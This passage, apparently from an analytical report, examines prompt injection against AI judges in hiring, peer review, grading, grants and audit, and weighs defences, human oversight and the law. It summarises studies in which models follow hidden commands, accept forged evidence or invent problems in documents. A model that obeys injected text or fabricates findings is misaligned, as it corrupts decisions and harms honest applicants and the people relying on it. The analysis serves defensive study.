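If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency evaluated the file she submitted, used the approved model and rubric, and didn't alter the scores afterwards. The auditor can also repeat the cleaning to see whether the agency removed anything it shouldn't have. This matters because the cleaning happens outside the sealed area. Bicakci writes that the report on suspicious content becomes part of the bundle, but leaves it out of the formal list of what the software signs. An agency building the system should add the report to that list, or someone could change it later.

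Bicakci says that none of this shows the evaluation is fair. A biased model with a bad rubric would still produce a valid record. The design also requires trust in the processor's manufacturer and whoever maintains the approved list. If the agency maintains its own list, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

### Should applicants know how they will be judged?

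Experiments on adaptive attacks partly support Bicakci's worry that applicants who know the model and rubric will tailor their submissions to both. When Kurakin and colleagues let the weaker attacker read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, Argon resisted in 92% of scenarios instead of 100%. Attackers also did better with more attempts, so an evaluator has good reason to limit how often anyone can query its judge.

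But secrecy is weaker protection than Bicakci suggests. Bicakci writes that an applicant who can't observe the model can't systematically exploit it. Applicants can still rehearse on popular models, however, and in Bicakci's design they receive score reports, which they can compare. Bicakci acknowledges that people could also infer something from the pattern of funding decisions. Former reviewers and staff may already know the rubric. If it leaks, a few well-connected applicants gain information that the agency could have given everyone by publishing it.

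Applicants also have a fair claim to know the criteria. They can't prepare properly for a standard they haven't seen, or argue on appeal that the agency misapplied it. An auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved rubric, but that does little to help an applicant who thinks the rubric itself is unreasonable.

Hiding the rule can increase the evaluator's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator that judges a series of applicants and can change its rule each time. If the evaluator reveals its current rule, applicants adapt to it, and the evaluator can anticipate what they will do. If it hides the rule, applicants adapt to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule gets γ times the weight of the one that followed it, with γ between 0 and 1.

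Shao and colleagues prove that in the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the setting. The first factor is 10 when γ = 0.9. The second, k, is the largest number of honest profiles that people could disguise as the same profile. For text, k could be very large, because an applicant can edit almost any résumé to look like almost any other.

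This result doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns the worst case and assumes that applicants know the past rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. Bicakci's agency would keep even its old rubrics secret. The theory also assumes that some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly even after they had adapted to it. No such rule exists if anyone can add the same sentence and be accepted, so the theory is more relevant to applicants who tailor their proposals than to those who inject commands.

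The best compromise seems to be publishing the criteria while keeping the exact model, prompt and screening rules private. An applicant who knows that an agency values a realistic budget can write a better proposal, but knowing the model and prompt would mostly help her rehearse an attack. Bicakci's signed record would work just as well with a public rubric. The agency should still test its judge against people who know everything about it, because the private details may leak.

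### Instructions, hidden data and persuasion

The defences differ most in what they can do about text that contains no command:

| Defence | Instructions | Hidden data | Visible persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing only visible text | Removes hidden ones | Removes it | No effect |
| Screening | Catches many crude ones | Works if the detector examines the page as well as the text | Little effect |
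| Marking text as data | Stops some simple ones | No effect | No effect |
| Training to resist | Stops many copied ones, fewer adapted ones | No effect | Little effect |
| Counterfactual scoring | May catch those that override the rubric | No effect | Little effect |
| Several judges | Helps if the judges fail differently | Little effect | Reduces one model's quirks |
| Outside evidence | Can expose an undeserved verdict | Exposes false claims | Exposes false claims |
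| Penalties | Deter if detection is likely | Deter if detection is likely | Suitable only for lies |

An evaluator with a small budget should start by showing the judge only visible text. This excludes both commands and skills listed in hidden text, with no need to tell them apart. Some applicants will respond by moving their keywords or invented jobs into the visible text. That is still an improvement if a recruiter reads the résumé, because she can ask about them. If only the model reads it, the employer will have to check the claims some other way.

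## Does a human decision-maker behind the model close the gap?

A person who judges the original document before seeing the model's recommendation can catch many injections. Human review catches far fewer when the person sees only the applicants the model has picked, reads only the model's summary, or sees its recommendation first.

### What a person can catch

Some laws require human oversight of important AI decisions, and there are good reasons for it besides the law. Hidden text can't sway a recruiter who reads the résumé as it appears on the page, and a visible command to recommend the applicant would make her suspicious. She may also notice an absurd verdict, such as full marks for a nursing applicant who has no licence. In an interview, she can ask about the five years an applicant claims to have spent working with a database system. Her employer can also hold her responsible for her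 choice.

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. Some had come to distrust résumés that matched the job advert too neatly, and one said that a perfect candidate made her dig into the person's experience.

People can also use a model without copying its leniency. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by models gave papers much higher scores than human reviews did. But *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in which limited help from LLMs barely changed the scores. Papers averaged 3.31 out of 6 when reviewers had to work without LLMs, and 3.32 when reviewers could use one to understand the work or polish their writing.

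This is reassuring about ordinary papers, but a few papers containing injected prompts would hardly change either average. The rules also didn't fully separate the two groups, since 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM.

### The applicants nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the judge forwards 50 to a recruiter, including ten who were selected only because of prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés, which would be about ten in this pool. The example assumes that every injection works.

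The recruiter interviews all 50 and exposes all ten cheats, and the employer hires someone honest. But the ten honest applicants whom the cheats displaced are still among the 950 rejected. The interviews can't identify them, so the employer may conclude that its safeguards worked.

Ten people lost an interview they had earned, but the employer's loss depends on how accurately the judge ranks applicants. If the ranking is accurate, those ten were the weakest of the 50 who belonged on the shortlist and probably wouldn't have got the job. If the judge is only a rough filter, and each of those 50 was equally likely to be the best, there is a 20% chance that the best applicant never got an interview.

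One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study said she trusted her AI tool enough that she didn't need to double-check whom it had filtered out. Another could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved, yet still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. These cases show that someone can be formally in charge of a decision without looking at the people it excludes, though a study of 22 people can't show how common this is.

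*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can check a list of recommended candidates and then search for others by hand. That search could find someone the model overlooked, if the recruiter thinks it is worth doing.

### Reading the model's summary

A reviewer who reads only a summary loses the advantage of seeing the original page. Interviews can be reduced to summaries too. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they passed AI-written interview summaries to hiring managers, and one said people very rarely went back to the transcript. The interview is then a weaker safeguard, because the model is again reading words the applicant chose.

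A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples of résumé summaries whose tone changed with the candidate's name. GPT-4o-mini linked one candidate's background to an "innovative" environment and the matching candidate's to the "communicative" side of the same job. These examples were chosen because the contrast was large. Still, if a name can change the tone, a sentence written for that purpose probably can too. There are signs of the same problem in GPT-5.4's reviews, which sometimes contained fewer criticisms after an injection even when the rating didn't rise.

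An editor looking for strange or gushing language could easily miss a review influenced by an injection. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a model's reviews of injected papers used almost the same vocabulary as its ordinary reviews. When Keuper compared the points that reviewers made, a request for a positive review even seemed to bring the model's points closer to those of human reviewers.

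### Injected text that got past reviewers

No published experiment seems to have given human reviewers verdicts corrupted by prompt injection and counted how many they corrected. Keuper's experiment, for example, assumed a careless reviewer who hands the whole task to a public chatbot, so it had no human check to test.

The closest evidence comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers themselves hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban on LLMs. Any LLM that followed the instructions would include two phrases in its output. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance.

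Kim and colleagues report that the test flagged about 800 of roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban (about 1.5%) and nearly 1,000 of roughly 34,000 reviews by people who were allowed limited help (2.9%). In each case, the person responsible for the whole review submitted it with the injected words still in it. Reviewers under the ban had a strong reason to delete anything suspicious, because the organisers could reject the reviewers' own papers, and they rejected 497 this way.

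These percentages don't measure how often people miss an injection, because nobody knows how many reviewers gave the paper to an LLM, how many models ignored the hidden instructions, or how many reviewers deleted the phrases. An odd phrase is also easier to overlook than a verdict that contradicts the reviewer's own opinion, though a reviewer who hasn't formed an opinion can't notice such a contradiction.

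### How recommendations sway people

Most employers that use AI in hiring keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's own experiment, run at the University of Washington, tested how much independent judgement human reviewers add.

Each of 528 online participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was a decoy whose résumé described the wrong occupation. Participants first chose without help, then chose for other jobs with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

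For high-status jobs, participants without AI help chose more white than non-white applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended no white applicants. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from its recommendations. Hiring experience made no clear difference. A severely biased AI could sway even participants who rated its recommendations as poor.

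An injected verdict might be less persuasive than these figures suggest. After ruling out the decoy, participants had to drop one of four equally good applicants, so following the AI was a harmless way to break the tie. An injection often promotes a weaker applicant, but the only weak applicant in this experiment was the decoy, which the AI never recommended. Participants still chose the decoy in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%). Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, so their results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

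Professionals with money at stake deferred much less in an earlier experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Two-thirds saw an AI's grades predicting each applicant's performance, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had actually performed. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

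That is close to a coin toss, but an AI whose grades favoured men and Germans still shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants followed it as readily as a fairer one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. A reviewer who mostly ignores the model is hard to fool through it, but the employer then gains little from using the model.

A diagnosis can be wrong, so medical studies can measure lost accuracy, which the University of Washington experiment did not. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can also increase it. A corrupted judge's explanation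 will often repeat the applicant's claims, which a recruiter can't check quickly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Rejecting an applicant the model recommends can also take extra work, because it may mean opening her file and writing a justification, while accepting her takes one click.

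People who have seen a model do well on honest papers have good reason to rely on it, but this leaves them less prepared for a dishonest paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses collected after a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

### Changing the order of work

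The table shows several ways to arrange human and model review, using the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and a shortlist of 50. It allows one minute per résumé, roughly the time Wilson and colleagues gave participants in order to match real screening.

| Arrangement | Honest applicants missing from the shortlist | Misleading summaries | Deference to the model | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
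| A person scores every résumé, then sees the model's score | Finds them | Avoids them | Reduces it | About 17 hours |
| A person scores only the shortlist before seeing the model's scores | No help | Avoids them | Reduces it | 50 minutes |
| The model only flags omissions, and a person reads everything | Finds them | Avoids them | Reduces it, but people may miss what the model doesn't flag | About 17 hours, plus time to check the flags |
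| A person also reads 50 random rejections in full | Usually finds none of them | Avoids them for those 50 | Avoids it if the scores are hidden | 50 extra minutes |

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The AI can still help them when they decide first. In a 2026 randomised trial cited in *AI Consilium*, AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

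People can still abandon a good first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, discusses measuring automation bias by how often a wrong AI output overrides a person's correct first judgement. An evaluator should therefore save the first score and ask for a reason, based on the original document, before anyone changes that score. This adds almost no reading time for papers and grants that people already read in full.

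Exam boards use a form of human review in which nobody has to reconsider a score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* describes how two people independently mark each essay in Estonia's upper secondary exam, with a third reading if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading. If a model replaced one of the two markers and the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the number of human readings would fall by almost half.

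But that threshold could miss many injections. The command the same researchers tested on younger students' essays raised marks by an average of 24% of the available points. If the threshold also refers to available points, a typical injected essay wouldn't get a third reading, and averaging the two marks would leave the student with half the gain.

A model that only lists missing documents or unsupported claims gives no score that an injection could raise. An injection could still stop it from flagging a problem, and people tend to overlook problems that an automated aid hasn't pointed out. Bicakci's design for grant agencies has a similar weakness, because the model flags what deserves the human panel's attention.

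Losing those flags would matter, because people miss a lot without help. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw deliberately inserted into a paper. The model could instead comment on the reviewer's draft review. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, making them more informative.

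If a recruiter reads a random sample of 50 résumés from the 950 rejected applicants, the chance that it includes any of the ten who lost their places is only 42%. For a 95% chance, the recruiter would have to read about 250, which would take more than four hours, and would still miss most of the ten. Random sampling is more useful for estimating how often the judge rejects good applicants, whatever the cause.

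Reading the applicants just below the cut finds more wrongly rejected people in the same time than sampling at random. If the judge scores each résumé separately, ten injectors can push an honest applicant down by at most ten places. The ten missing applicants would be in places 51 to 60, and a recruiter could read all their résumés in ten minutes. She won't know how many people injected, but reading the next 50 résumés would cover up to 50 successful injections. She should read them without seeing their ranks, or she may assume that they belong below the cut. If the judge only passes or fails applicants, she can't tell who was just below the cut and has to sample at random.

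## Which hiring, reviewing, grading, grant and audit decisions can be delegated?

An evaluator can leave a decision to a model if somebody would notice a mistake and could easily reverse it. Marking a practice essay meets that condition, because the student sees the mark and can ask the teacher about it. Rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't, because nobody looks at the application again. If a decision depends on facts outside the submission, such as an applicant's work history or a company's debts, the evaluator also needs some evidence from a source other than the submitter.

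The table shows how the five kinds of decision commonly work, though practice varies between countries and organisations.

| | Hiring | Research papers | Grading | Grants | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | Applicant | Authors | Student | Applicant | Mostly the company |
| Ranking or threshold | Mostly ranking | Threshold in principle, ranking where space is short | Mostly threshold | Ranking | Threshold |
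| Independent checks on claims | Possible, but usually only for finalists | Partial, and expensive | Rarely needed if the exam is supervised | Possible for past work, not for plans | Required |
| Cost of a wrong acceptance | A poor hire | A false result that others build on | An unearned qualification | Wasted money | Investors and lenders rely on false accounts |
| Cost of a wrong rejection | A lost job, usually unnoticed | Delay, since authors can submit elsewhere | A blocked place or career | Research that may never happen | Unjustified doubt about a sound company |
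| Repeated contact | Rare | Occasional | Frequent in class, rare in national exams | Fairly common | Usually every year |
| Penalties | Rejection, or dismissal later | Rejection or retraction | Lost marks or exclusion | Repayment or a ban | Fines or prosecution |
| Right of appeal | Rare | Sometimes, to the editor | Common | Often limited to procedure | The company can dispute findings before the report |

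Appeals mostly correct decisions that were too harsh. A student won't complain that her mark is too high, so appeals seldom expose a successful injection. In a competition, an honest applicant who lost a place to someone who used an injection could complain, but she usually has no way of knowing why she lost.

Audits have safeguards against corruption, although they look the easiest of the five to corrupt because the company supplies most of the evidence. The auditor can compare this year's records with last year's, and works under rules that anticipate this reliance on the company.

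### Why auditors look outside the company

In a financial audit, an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 500 or a national edition, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). Both standards treat evidence from independent sources as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

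Suppose a company claims that a customer owes it €2 million. The auditor could ask the finance director, but under AS 1105 the word of the company's staff is never enough by itself. She could look at the invoice, but the company wrote that too, so she would have to test either the accuracy and completeness of its records or the controls meant to ensure them. A confirmation, in which the customer writes directly to the auditor, is better evidence.

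If the company forwards the customer's reply as a PDF, the company could have changed the figure first. According to PCAOB (2025), US auditors must now address this risk explicitly in audits of fiscal years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They must find out where the company got the file and how it handled it, then test either the file for changes or the company's controls over such files. The same risk exists when an AI tool reads bank statements supplied by the company, however well it reads them.

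The preference for outside sources has exceptions. IAASA's edition warns that an independent source may not know the facts, and that an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. Under AS 1105, the more a company can influence its expert, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence has to be.

AS 1105 says that collecting more evidence of the same type can't compensate for its poor quality, so having a model read a million of the company's own invoices doesn't fix weak evidence. The model also can't find a debt missing from the company's records by studying the debts recorded there. To look for missing debts, IAASA's edition suggests evidence such as later payments and suppliers' statements.

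Software can do a lot of audit work alone, such as adding up every invoice, matching each one to a payment and flagging duplicates, and a person can check any result against the records. AS 1105 allows auditors to examine every item where they can automate a procedure effectively. Much of this needs only ordinary software, which can't follow an instruction in an invoice because it doesn't interpret the text.

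An LLM can summarise contracts for the auditor, compare them with the accounts and suggest questions for management. But when deciding whether a sale took place or an asset exists, the auditor should rely partly on evidence that never passed through the company, and she should form the final opinion herself. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, warns that auditors may gradually stop challenging AI output that looks credible.

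### Has anyone tested an AI auditor?

No published study appears to have tested prompt injection against an AI tool that audits financial statements. The closest study, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), comes from manufacturing. It tested five models that turned industrial documents into compliance paperwork, such as hazard summaries, customs classifications and structured versions of suppliers' offers. Injections hidden in the documents succeeded 57.0% of the time.

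The most effective injections labeled a true fact as wrong and supplied a false one to use instead. Across all the tests, including some with the injection in the user's prompt, these worked every time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper gives two different version numbers). However, that Claude model never followed a blunt command to override its instructions.

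A supplier that writes its own data sheet can enter a false figure without this attack. The attack matters more when the file also contains someone else's findings, such as a laboratory's test results, and the supplier wants a different number attributed to the laboratory. A forwarded bank statement poses much the same problem. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, as an auditor would. Their documents were synthetic and three of their models were small and fairly old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern audit tool would perform.

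Code audits are another partial comparison. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested 22 models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The models received only the compiled program, not the source code a programmer writes. They detected a built-in way to take depositors' money in 41.0% of runs when the contract was straightforward, and in 21.0% when its design was meant to mislead them. Schefold contrasts this with an earlier study in which misleading comments hardly affected models that could read the source code, probably because they could check the comments against it.

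Tests of AI on financial statements mostly leave out this kind of deception. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a faulty statement and the transactions behind it, and asks it to find the planted error, such as a missing row or a misclassified item. That is a fair test of bookkeeping, but a dishonest company would falsify the transactions as well. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) is closer to real fraud because it draws on company filings and US enforcement cases, though it also warns that a model's predictions shouldn't replace professional auditors.

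An AI judge that resists injection could still be fooled by forged evidence. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, describes a case where an agent's only evidence of where to send a payment is a forged invoice. The agent reasons correctly from the invoice and pays the attacker. The paper recommends signed records and checks with the issuer.

A model can also report problems that an honest company doesn't have. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find absurd statements planted in academic documents. When it had more documents than it could process, it invented plausible absurdities. An auditor who uses a model to search for problems therefore needs to see the exact passage that each reported problem is based on.

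The board that writes the international auditing standard has proposed stronger requirements for judging whether information is reliable, and is taking comments until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). The proposal sets out general principles rather than rules for particular technologies, so auditors will probably have to work out for themselves how they apply to prompt injection.

### Where the auditors' rule carries over

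The auditors' rule concerns claims about the world outside the submission, so it matters less when the submission itself is being assessed. An examiner can judge whether an essay's argument makes sense without an outside source, and a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

Most of a résumé consists of claims about the past, so the rule applies to hiring almost unchanged. A university can confirm a degree and a licensing body can confirm a licence, as long as the employer contacts them directly. A referee chosen by the applicant, like an expert hired by the company under audit, may know a lot but isn't independent. Thorough checking is harder in hiring because an auditor may spend weeks on one company, while a recruiter may have a minute for each of 500 applicants.

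An employer can avoid part of that cost by producing its own evidence. Auditors trust evidence they obtain directly more than evidence that reaches them through others, and a short supervised work test gives an employer the same advantage. An applicant who invented five years' experience with a database system would find it hard to fake using it while someone watches.

In hiring, a model can ask for missing documents, arrange interviews and check licence numbers against a public register without much supervision. It can also point out gaps in a work history or draft interview questions for a recruiter. It shouldn't reject people because of how their résumés read. An employer that can't read 1,000 résumés could instead ask for two or three facts it can verify, use ordinary software to screen applicants on those facts, and give everyone who qualifies a work test.

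In grading, the school mostly needs independent evidence of who wrote the essay, and a supervised exam provides it. This makes false evidence less of a problem than in hiring, so commands to the judge matter relatively more. A model can mark practice work alone. It can also replace one of two markers in an important exam, on two conditions. The other marker must be a person who doesn't see the model's score, and the gap between the two scores that triggers a third reading must be smaller than Estonia's, because a typical injection could change the score by too little to reach Estonia's threshold. A model shouldn't decide alone whether someone graduates.

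A reviewer can check a research paper's reasoning from the text, as with an essay, but the text can't confirm that the experiment happened as described, just as a résumé can't confirm the work history it lists. Rerunning the analysis catches many errors, but it relies on data the authors supplied, much as an auditor who checks only a company's ledger relies on the company's own records. Fully independent evidence would require another laboratory to repeat the work, and no journal can arrange that for every submission.

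A model can check by itself whether a paper's percentages add up and whether its references appear in an outside database. It can also suggest possible errors to a reviewer who has already read the paper. Reviewers and editors should still decide whether to accept the paper, although they too have to take much of what it reports on trust.

Grants are the hardest case for the auditors' rule, because nobody can confirm research that hasn't happened. A funder can verify an applicant's publications, the price of a microscope, or a partner's promise to take part. But it has to judge the plan itself on its merits, and even a panel of independent experts has to rely on the proposal the applicant wrote.

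A model can check a proposal's eligibility, missing sections and budget arithmetic, with a person confirming any failure before it excludes an applicant. When a model scores the science, its scores should at most support human judgment. In Bicakci's design, a human panel makes the funding decision and logs its disagreements with the model's scores, and the agency records the decision separately from those scores. If the panel repeatedly finds that the model overrated the same kind of proposal, the agency has probably found a flaw that applicants could exploit.

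### One trick, many evaluators

Human judges make different mistakes, so a cover letter that charms one recruiter may irritate the next. If many employers use the same model, a trick that works on one employer may work on all of them. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after fields in which every plant is vulnerable to the same disease.

Most research on monoculture concerns honest applicants who get rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If n firms rank people at random and independently, the share who get no interview is

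(1 − 0.25)ⁿ

If five firms each reject 75% of applicants independently, about 24% of applicants are rejected by all five. If the firms all use exactly the same ranking, that share rises to 75%. In the paper's experiments, far more people missed out when every firm used the same model than when firms used different ones.

Real hiring data show a weaker form of the same effect. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one company's algorithms between 2018 and 2022. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. They recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so if every decision had been independent and equally strict, about 0.02% of these applicants would have been rejected from all ten. That comparison is crude because some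 positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce in their own analysis. In an older study of 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, they found that rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The study shows that a single supplier's tools can link decisions that used to be separate. But these algorithms scored how people played online games, not what they wrote, so the study can't show that an injected sentence would work on more than one employer's tools.

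Using several suppliers may not fully restore the variety. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested how ten open models from different developers chose between pairs of applicants, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all the models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of that increase is welcome, because the models got better at choosing people whose qualifications matched the job. But they also came to share a bias, becoming less likely to choose older applicants.

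Nobody seems to have measured how monoculture affects prompt injection, but a simple example shows the risk. Suppose a trick fools one model in ten. If 100 employers each use a different model, the trick gets past about ten of them. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still ten, but the trick has a 10% chance of getting past all of them and a 90% chance of getting past none.

Applicants and the services that write their résumés can learn from results, dropping tricks that fail and copying those that work. They would need many tricks to influence 100 different models, but if every application goes to the same model, they can keep looking until they find one trick that works everywhere, and whoever finds it could sell it.

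A shared model also helps the defence, because the supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once and may notice the same odd passage arriving at dozens of employers. Systems that share a model aren't always equally vulnerable. In the experiments described earlier, which used different prompts and rubrics, GPT-5-mini's results ranged from complete capture to no changed decisions. The risk is probably greatest when one supplier sells the same model with the same prompt to many customers, or when a national exam board marks every script with one system.

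### Human judges get things wrong too

Defenders of AI judges can fairly point out that human judges are unreliable. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that 51% of 69 appeals in Estonia's upper secondary essay exam led to a higher mark in 2023, as did 60% of 96 appeals in 2024, even though two trained markers had already read each essay. Only about 1% of students appealed, and they presumably had better grounds than most, so these figures don't give the overall error rate.

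Human judges also respond to things unrelated to merit. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which US employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, though the gap varied a lot between employers.

An evaluator should therefore compare a model with the people it would replace, not with a perfect judge. Let h be the share of submissions that people misjudge, m the share that the model misjudges when nobody cheats, p the share that contain an injection and f the share of injections that work. When every submission faces a fixed standard, the model makes fewer mistakes overall if

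m + pf < h

If people misjudge 10% of submissions and the model misjudges 6%, the model makes fewer mistakes until successful injections reach 4% of submissions. In a competition for fixed places, each successful injection also displaces an honest person, which makes two mistakes, so the model loses its advantage at 2%. If 1% of submissions contained an injection, the rate for hidden text in résumés, the model would still make fewer mistakes in both cases, even if every injection worked.

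The error rates are invented, but an evaluator could estimate its own. An AI judge is also easier to test than a human one, because a researcher can give a model the same essay with and without an injected sentence, while a teacher who marks the essay twice will remember it.

But the comparison counts all mistakes equally, even though some are worse than others. A tired marker's errors fall more or less at random, while injection rewards people for cheating. The human error rate is also unlikely to double in a month, whereas p could if a trick became widely known. A model that is better than people today could become worse than them before the evaluator next checks it. So the unreliability of human judges is a good reason to consider using a model, but it doesn't justify ignoring injection.

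### Support only, tested delegation, or a different process

Many advisers think a model should only support a human decision. The US law firm Mintz (2026) tells employers to inspect résumés for hidden content. The Mondaq version of its article says that AI tools shouldn't make or finalise hiring decisions by themselves, and calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard". *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* cites a report from the US government's Office of Educational Technology that similarly recommends that educators keep the authority to decide.

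The best argument for requiring meaningful human review is that a person can be held responsible. She can explain a decision on appeal and lose her job over a bad one. She can also notice something that no test anticipated. But "meaningful" needs a definition, because a rule that a person must approve each decision protects few people unless it also specifies what she has to read first.

Others would let a model make the decision, provided it passes suitable tests. Some large exams already do this. PTE Academic, an English test, uses fully automated scoring, and in research cited by the Estonian study, test-takers valued the consistency of the scoring but doubted that it captured nuance. Delegation is attractive where human judgement is slow and inconsistent, and it would let a school mark far more practice work than its teachers could.

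It is hard to decide what counts as passing a test for prompt injection. If an evaluator tries 300 injections and all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, but only for injections like the ones it tried. A sensible evaluator would pay somebody to try to manipulate the judge, decide in advance what result would make it stop using the judge, and repeat the tests after every update. For a final exam or a funding decision, this may cost more than paying human readers.

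Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) quotes Deepali Vyas, a recruiter who has spent more than 25 years placing senior executives. She argues that if a hiring process can't tell a great candidate from a well-prompted one, the process is at fault. She adds that automated screening also rejects good people whose careers don't match the expected pattern.

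Vyas's argument is strong for hiring. Applicants hid keywords in résumés before LLMs screened them, which suggests that the underlying problem is choosing people by what they write about themselves. Better protection against injection would not solve that problem. An employer that shifted effort from reading résumés to testing skills would be less vulnerable to hidden text and would probably make better hires.

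Applicants who inject prompts still aren't blameless, because the applicants who lose out to them had no part in designing the process. Some evaluators also can't switch to a better method, such as a funder who can't use a ten-minute practical test to judge a proposal for a five-year research project.

A funder could still make injection less profitable by changing how it uses the scores. Suppose 100 of 300 proposals are good enough to fund and there is money for 30. If the funder picks the 30 highest-ranked proposals, an injection that lifts a weak proposal to the top guarantees it a grant. If the funder draws lots among all the proposals that meet the standard, the same injection gives it only about a 30% chance. The drawback is that the best proposals have the same chance as the merely good ones, which is easier to accept when reviewers can't reliably tell them apart.

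The case for using AI only to support human decisions seems strongest in audit and grants, where a wrong decision is expensive and nobody can make the right one from the submitted text alone. Delegating to a tested AI suits practice grading and routine checks. In hiring, changing the process would probably help more than either approach, since most employers already have a way to see candidates work before choosing whom to hire.

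### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses of AI, which includes evaluating learning outcomes, deciding student admissions, filtering job applications and evaluating job candidates. The list doesn't name peer review, research grants or financial audits.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden command to recommend an applicant fits that description well, but an invented job fits it less well because even a model that works perfectly would treat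 the job as real.

The Estonian study concludes that, under these rules, a school system can't mark important exams automatically without meaningful human control. This is a cautious reading, because the Act requires effective oversight of the system but doesn't say that a person must redo every mark. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, which may include checking whether an application is complete. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, and software that ranks applicants on their work history and abilities normally involves profiling.

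These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Employers and schools in the EU already have to follow data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, with some exceptions.

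The National Council of Justice's rule on human review already binds Brazil's courts, but it is harder to ensure that the review happens. Rafael Leite, a federal judge who worked on the council's AI programme, told the BBC in the report carried by Correio Braziliense that AI use has probably reached every court, because staff can use public tools regardless of what their court has approved.

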